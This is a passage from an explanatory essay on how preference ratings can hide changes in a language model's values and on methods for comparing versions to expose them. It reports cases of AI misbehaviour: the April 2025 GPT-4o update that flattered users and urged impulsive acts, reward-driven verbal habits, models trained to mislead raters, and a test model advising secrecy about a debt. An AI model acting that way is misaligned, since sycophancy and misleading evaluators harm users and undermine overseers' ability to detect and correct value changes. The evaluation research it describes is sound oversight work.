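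Preference training can move values much further when the paired responses differ in values. The researchers had another model write a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained models to prefer one side. With DPO, Llama 3 3B's support for immigration rose by 53 points when training favoured the supporting responses, and its opposition rose by 46 points when training favoured the opposing ones. On abortion, opposition rose by 90 points. PPO penalises departures from the starting model, so it had little effect on Llama 3 3B, but it moved several stances by 40 points or more in one of the other models.

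These results weaken the claim that ordinary ratings cause large value changes, but they make it more likely that ratings fail to reveal such changes. If two responses nearly always take the same stance, a vote between them provides almost no information about stances, so it can't be used to teach the model a new stance or to detect that fine-tuning has already changed the old one.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in much larger models in 2026. The team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the untuned versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released versions, which had gone through every stage of training. The results were very similar on tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe responses, needless refusals and cheating at a programming task. The team hadn't expected this, and it warns that other companies' models may differ. The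 stages it left out also include more than training on human ratings.

Ratings could still affect values that are closer to style. Bhatia and colleagues measured stances on public issues, and the two responses in an ordinary pair seldom differ on these. Responses do often differ in how much they agree with the user, and Arena voters favoured agreement even with bad moral judgements. The most prominent case of ratings apparently changing a released model's values involved this preference for agreeing with the user.

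### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thinks the user ratings probably made this worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable responses.

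The review then went mostly well. The update did well in offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts before release, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. A/B tests also count thumbs ratings, so the same kind of approval helped both train the update and justify releasing it.

Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk before, and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company had to weigh a few testers' impressions against good test results and satisfied users, and released the update.

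By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that this was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its reviews and treat problems such as deception, unreliability or personality issues as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It promised to give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even subtle updates.

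Only part of this was masking. If the users in the A/B test enjoyed being agreed with, as people did in the experiments on sycophantic replies, then the value change itself raised the ratings, and users were approving of it, although they may not have recognised it as a change in values. The testers' reactions are closer to masking, since the new tone may have distracted them from what the model was endorsing. But some testers did sense a problem, and those who complained about a gushing tone may have been objecting to sycophancy.

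The lack of a sycophancy test probably mattered more. OpenAI itself calls the model noticeably more sycophantic, so the model would presumably have done badly on such a test, and the score would have supported the testers' unease. The test would have been easy to justify because OpenAI already knew about the risk. Adding a test wouldn't work for a value that nobody had thought to measure.

OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update. The company also wrote the explanation of the cause itself, within days of the event. Still, the case is consistent with a difference between raters who judge other people's conversations and users who judge their own. Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction. They doubt that Wen and colleagues' results are strong evidence about ratings from paid annotators, but they accept that training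 on users' feedback has misled people in practice.

### A habit that no test flagged

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a sillier problem that lasted much longer. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model spoke to them in an oddly familiar way. OpenAI checked it for verbal habits and included "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check because a safety researcher had run into them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. That didn't seem alarming, but mentions of the creatures became even more common in GPT-5.4.

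OpenAI then traced the goblin mentions to an optional "Nerdy" personality. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage the personality had favoured responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit also spread to responses without the personality, partly because OpenAI reused some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

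A change in values could get through reviews the same way the goblin habit did, though that habit was a matter of style and OpenAI's account doesn't say that human votes produced the reward. No test score fell, and any single mention of a goblin was harmless or even charming. The problem was visible only in how often goblins appeared from one version to the next. A single suggestion not to worry a partner about a debt may be just as easy to defend. Such suggestions would also be harder to count, because advice to keep a secret can be worded in many ways, whereas a search for "goblin" finds most mentions of goblins.

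Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that preference training does little to change a model's stances directly. This is less reassuring if developers use highly rated responses as training examples for the next version, because raters' preferences then influence the stage of training that changes stances most.

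## Ways of comparing versions that bring value changes into view

A developer who doesn't trust an overall vote can change what raters see, what they are asked or which prompts they get. The developer can also skip the vote and have a language model describe how two versions differ. Each method reveals only some value changes.

### Equalising style

Style control adjusts the scores after raters have voted. Developers can instead match the responses in style before raters see them. A language model rewrites both responses to the same length, layout and tone, instructed to leave the claims and advice unchanged, and raters vote on the rewritten pair. The model can also rewrite the old version's advice in the new version's style, which gives the developer something close to the copy they lack, one with the new version's style and the old values.

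Models asked to change one feature of a text can change others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had a model reverse the sentiment of responses from HH-RLHF and then reverse it back. If nothing else had changed, a reward model should have scored the final texts much like the originals, but the scores shifted. One source of unrequested changes is that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever rewrite it has been asked for.

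Their solution is to compare a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. For a response that had the trait to begin with, this gives:

effect = score(trait removed, then restored) - score(trait removed)

The rewriter has now corrected the typos in both texts, so the correction doesn't affect the difference between their scores. Reber and colleagues proved that this estimate of the average effect is correct if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and simply add to the score. They tested the method on reward models, but the controlled pairs described earlier applied the same logic to human raters.

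The condition about direction is doubtful for values, because a rewriter has values of its own. It might faithfully copy one version's advice to tell a partner, but soften the other version's advice to keep quiet or add a warning to it. Those side effects would affect only one version, so they wouldn't cancel out.

A rewriter can also delete the value difference. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), one model rewrote human comments on Reddit disputes to sound more receptive, and a second checked that each rewrite still blamed the same party about as strongly. A change in hedging alone didn't count as a change of verdict. That suits a study of receptiveness, but a check for value changes needs to be stricter. A rewrite could drop the warning that a joint mortgage application may reveal the debt without changing the verdict. A safer check is to list every claim, warning and recommendation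 before and after rewriting, and reject the rewrite if any has been removed, added or changed in strength. People should do some of this checking, because a model that treats a caveat as unimportant when rewriting may also overlook its absence when checking.

Length is the hardest feature to equalise. Shortening the longer response may remove some of its reasons, and lengthening the shorter one means padding it, which raters disliked in the controlled pairs. A developer could shorten the longer response in half the pairs, lengthen the shorter one in the other half, and check whether both halves give the same result.

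### Separate questions

If an overall vote mixes accuracy with length and charm, raters can be asked about accuracy alone. Wu and Aji tried this on their answers with planted errors, asking for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language and calculating an Elo rating for each. The table compares short correct answers with answers twice as long that contained several minor errors.

| Judge and question | Short, correct | Long, several minor errors |
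|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, overall | 1096 | 1206 |
| GPT-4, accuracy | 1158 | 993 |
| Crowd workers, overall | 970 | 1032 |
| Crowd workers, accuracy | 963 | 1036 |
| Experts, overall | 1029 | 1024 |
| Experts, accuracy | 1040 | 1044 |

Asking about accuracy separately reversed GPT-4's preference but did not help the crowd workers, who favoured the wrong answers by 62 points overall and by 73 points on accuracy. They also rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones (955 and 963). Wu and Aji report a significant improvement for automated judges, particularly on accuracy, but not for crowd workers.

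The halo effect could explain the difference. Workers who haven't checked the facts may answer all three questions from their general impression, so their three ratings reflect a single opinion. The design made this easier, because crowd workers rated all three qualities in one interface, while GPT-4 rated each in an independent query.

But independent queries don't remove the effect entirely. GPT-4 rated the language of long answers with major factual errors 420 points below that of correct ones, and the experts rated it 99 points lower. Some of the gap may be legitimate, since "language" included coherence and tone, and a reader may find advice to relieve stress with ten cups of coffee incoherent.

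Ignorance is a simpler explanation for the crowd's result, since a narrower question doesn't help people who can't tell that a fact is wrong.

Both problems are less serious when raters describe a response instead of grading it. A rater can find the answer to "Does this response recommend telling the partner?" in the text, and a general impression has little influence on it. Giving each question to different people would also help. But thinking of the question requires some idea of which value may have changed.

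### Choosing prompts

Most prompts don't show raters a value change, so it makes sense to look for ones that do. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) ranked prompts by how dissimilar two models' responses were, so that raters could focus on the most distinct pairs and skip likely ties. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) similarly chose a small set of prompts on which the models disagree most. Researchers had earlier used this principle to compare measures of image quality, according to *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026).

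These methods are meant to save raters' time, and whether they find value changes depends on how they measure disagreement. The 2023 method used the probabilities that models assign to the words they generate. A half-page answer with headings and a plain three-sentence answer could look very different on such a measure even if they gave the same advice, so a search for value changes has to compare recommendations.

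In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values that Claude expresses in ordinary use, and had three models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. They also added variants in which the user leans toward one of the two values. One user, for example, wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. After discarding failures, they had more than 410,000 requests.

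Twelve models responded to the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a range of possible responses, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), then matched the real responses to that range. The researchers found that asking a model directly for a number often gives inconsistent scores. They kept requests whose scores had a standard deviation of at least 1.5. With only two models, the scores would have to be at least three points apart.

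Even close relatives disagreed often. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues had 9,245 such requests for Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, and 10,160 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Disagreement also led to requests worth reviewing. On a random sample of requests, all five OpenAI models failed a check against OpenAI's published rules 1.1% of the time. Where those models disagreed strongly, the figure was 5.1%. (Three AI models did the checking, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time.)

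Two versions with identical values will sometimes disagree by chance. Suppose each recommends telling the partner 90% of the time. If each responds once, they will disagree in 18% of cases, half in each direction. If the new version recommends it only 30% of the time, the old version alone will recommend it in 63% of cases and the new version alone in 3%. So the direction of the disagreements is more informative than their number. Reviewers should also see fresh responses to the selected prompts, because those prompts were chosen for having original responses that were unusually far apart.

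The developer needs a random sample of real conversations to estimate how often the change affects ordinary users, because a set of divergent prompts can't show this.

### Automated descriptions

A developer who doesn't know what to look for can have a language model read pairs of responses from two models and propose differences. In Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues' *VibeCheck* (2024), GPT-4o reads small batches of pairs and suggests scales on which the responses differ, such as formal to friendly. Two other language models then judge which response in each pair is higher on each scale. They judge each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. VibeCheck drops scales on which the judges barely agree or the compared models barely differ. It then looks for new scales in the pairs where the remaining scales fail to identify which model wrote which response.

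Dunlap and colleagues applied this to Arena conversations. Using the scales, they identified the model 80% of the time and predicted users' votes 61% of the time. They also found a difference in values. GPT-4 and Claude commented on ethics and limitations much more than Llama 3 70B, which was more willing to give controversial responses.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from votes instead. A language model proposes principles that might explain each vote, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. It then tests how well each of these predicts the votes and keeps the best. To check the final list, another model uses it to vote on pairs that were not used to make it. When the researchers reversed the human votes in one dataset, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed votes with such a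 list and 27% without it. They warn that the list loses information and that a different list might explain the same votes. The method also can't reveal a value change that raters ignored, because it explains only their votes.

The Feedback Forensics toolkit, by Findeis and colleagues, avoids this by replacing the vote with a label for the model that wrote the response. The strength score described earlier then measures how much more one version shows a trait than the other. The Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick was more verbose than the other version (strength 0.97), used more bold and italic text (0.96) and was more enthusiastic (0.95). The score for acknowledging limits or uncertainty was only -0.03. Users can test the 40 standard traits, add their own or have the toolkit propose some.

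Rare traits are a problem for all three tools. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared a small model with a copy trained on risky financial advice. They generated descriptions of the differences from the models' responses to 1,000 ordinary user prompts, then tested the descriptions on 500 other prompts. One description, that the copy gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, applied to only 17 of the test prompts (3.4%) but identified the right model in all 17.

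That result is excellent for a safety check, but ordinary settings would have discarded it. VibeCheck drops a scale if the average difference between the models is below 0.05, and the difference here is 0.034. By default, Inverse Constitutional AI drops principles relevant to less than 10% of the data. Kempf and colleagues therefore give separate figures for how often a trait appears and how reliably it identifies the model, which avoids the strength score's problem with rare traits.

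Testing on new prompts matters because a language model will readily find a pattern in chance differences. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) gives pairs to the describing model, typically 20 at a time, and tests the model's hypotheses on new prompts.

Kempf and colleagues' other tests were less successful. One used a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Their methods revealed that its responses were shorter and worse, but not that it made this assumption, which never appeared openly in the responses. When they compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the differences they described were in style. For example, the share of responses with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The releases may still differ in values in ways that general prompts didn't bring out.

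The model that describes the differences between answers has its own biases. Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's findings on human and ChatGPT answers with those of 200 people who had read the same kind of material. VibeCheck found most of the same differences but missed that ChatGPT may fabricate facts. The researchers suspect this reflects a weakness in GPT-4o, the describing model, which can also fabricate facts.

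Findeis and colleagues measured another bias by changing the model that labels traits. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Gemini 2.5 Pro considerably more polite than GPT-4o (0.47), while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it less polite (-0.22). Changing the labeller typically shifted the difference between two companies' models on a trait by about 0.1, and by as much as 0.54. When both versions come from one company, some of this bias should cancel out, but a labeller trained much like the new version may still fail to flag odd advice. It's safer to use labellers from two companies and have people read the pairs behind each proposed trait.

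### Help for reviewers

Once a search has narrowed thousands of pairs to a few dozen, reviewers can spend much longer on each. Thirty-five comparisons at half an hour each take 17.5 hours.

Extra time probably helps raters catch errors that a careful reader could find. Wu and Aji's experts took about two minutes per comparison, so some of their advantage over the crowd may have come from spending longer. But the experiment on models that learned to mislead showed that raters who make an effort can still miss errors.

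Domain experts preferred verbosity less than non-experts did, and the gap was clearer in a subset of 1,000 MultiPref pairs that Findeis and colleagues analysed (0.23 compared with 0.35). Expertise helps less with moral judgement, since trained annotators missed nearly as much moral content as crowd workers did. Experts are most useful for the facts a value judgement depends on, such as what a mortgage lender will disclose.

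Written aids can direct a reviewer's attention. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a model find ten considerations that matter in moral dilemmas, including privacy. After participants chose between two actions, they saw statements about what their choice seemed to reveal, which they could confirm, remove or edit. In experiments with 450 people on dilemmas and 449 on films, using these considerations improved predictions of people's other choices, and participants' corrections improved them further. Improved predictions are better evidence than a reviewer's agreement alone, because people will defend a choice they never made. But Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how well a model learns someone's preferences, not whether that person notices a value change.

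A written critique could help a reviewer notice value changes by stating what each response recommends, what it leaves out and who else it affects. It should quote the relevant passages so that the reviewer can check the critique against them. A critique that only names the better response would pass the critic's own values on to the reviewer.

### The methods applied to the debt example

Suppose the developer of the chatbot in the debt example doesn't know that the new version is more likely to recommend secrecy. The methods would show different parts of the change.

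| Method | What it would show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated description on ordinary prompts | Longer, warmer responses with more headings | The advice on secrecy, if few prompts raise it or a cutoff removes it |
| Prompts that set candour against sparing someone's feelings | The old version recommends telling the partner much more often | A hint at secrecy that moves the score by less than three points |
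| Asking which response supports keeping the secret | Which version leans towards secrecy | Whether raters object, and any change nobody asked about |
| A vote on responses of equal style | Whether raters prefer one piece of advice | The whole change, if raters don't mind it or are evenly divided |
| Review by a debt adviser | The risk that a joint mortgage application reveals the debt | Whether a debt one can repay alone is a private matter |

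The developer should start with an automated description and a search for divergent prompts, because these can suggest that candour has changed. If the developer starts with the vote on equal style instead, the debt question will probably not be among the prompts. After the search, the developer can ask raters directly which version supports secrecy, using fresh responses, and take a random sample of real conversations to see how often the question comes up. A vote on equal style is most useful after that, when the developer knows what has changed and wants to know whether people mind.
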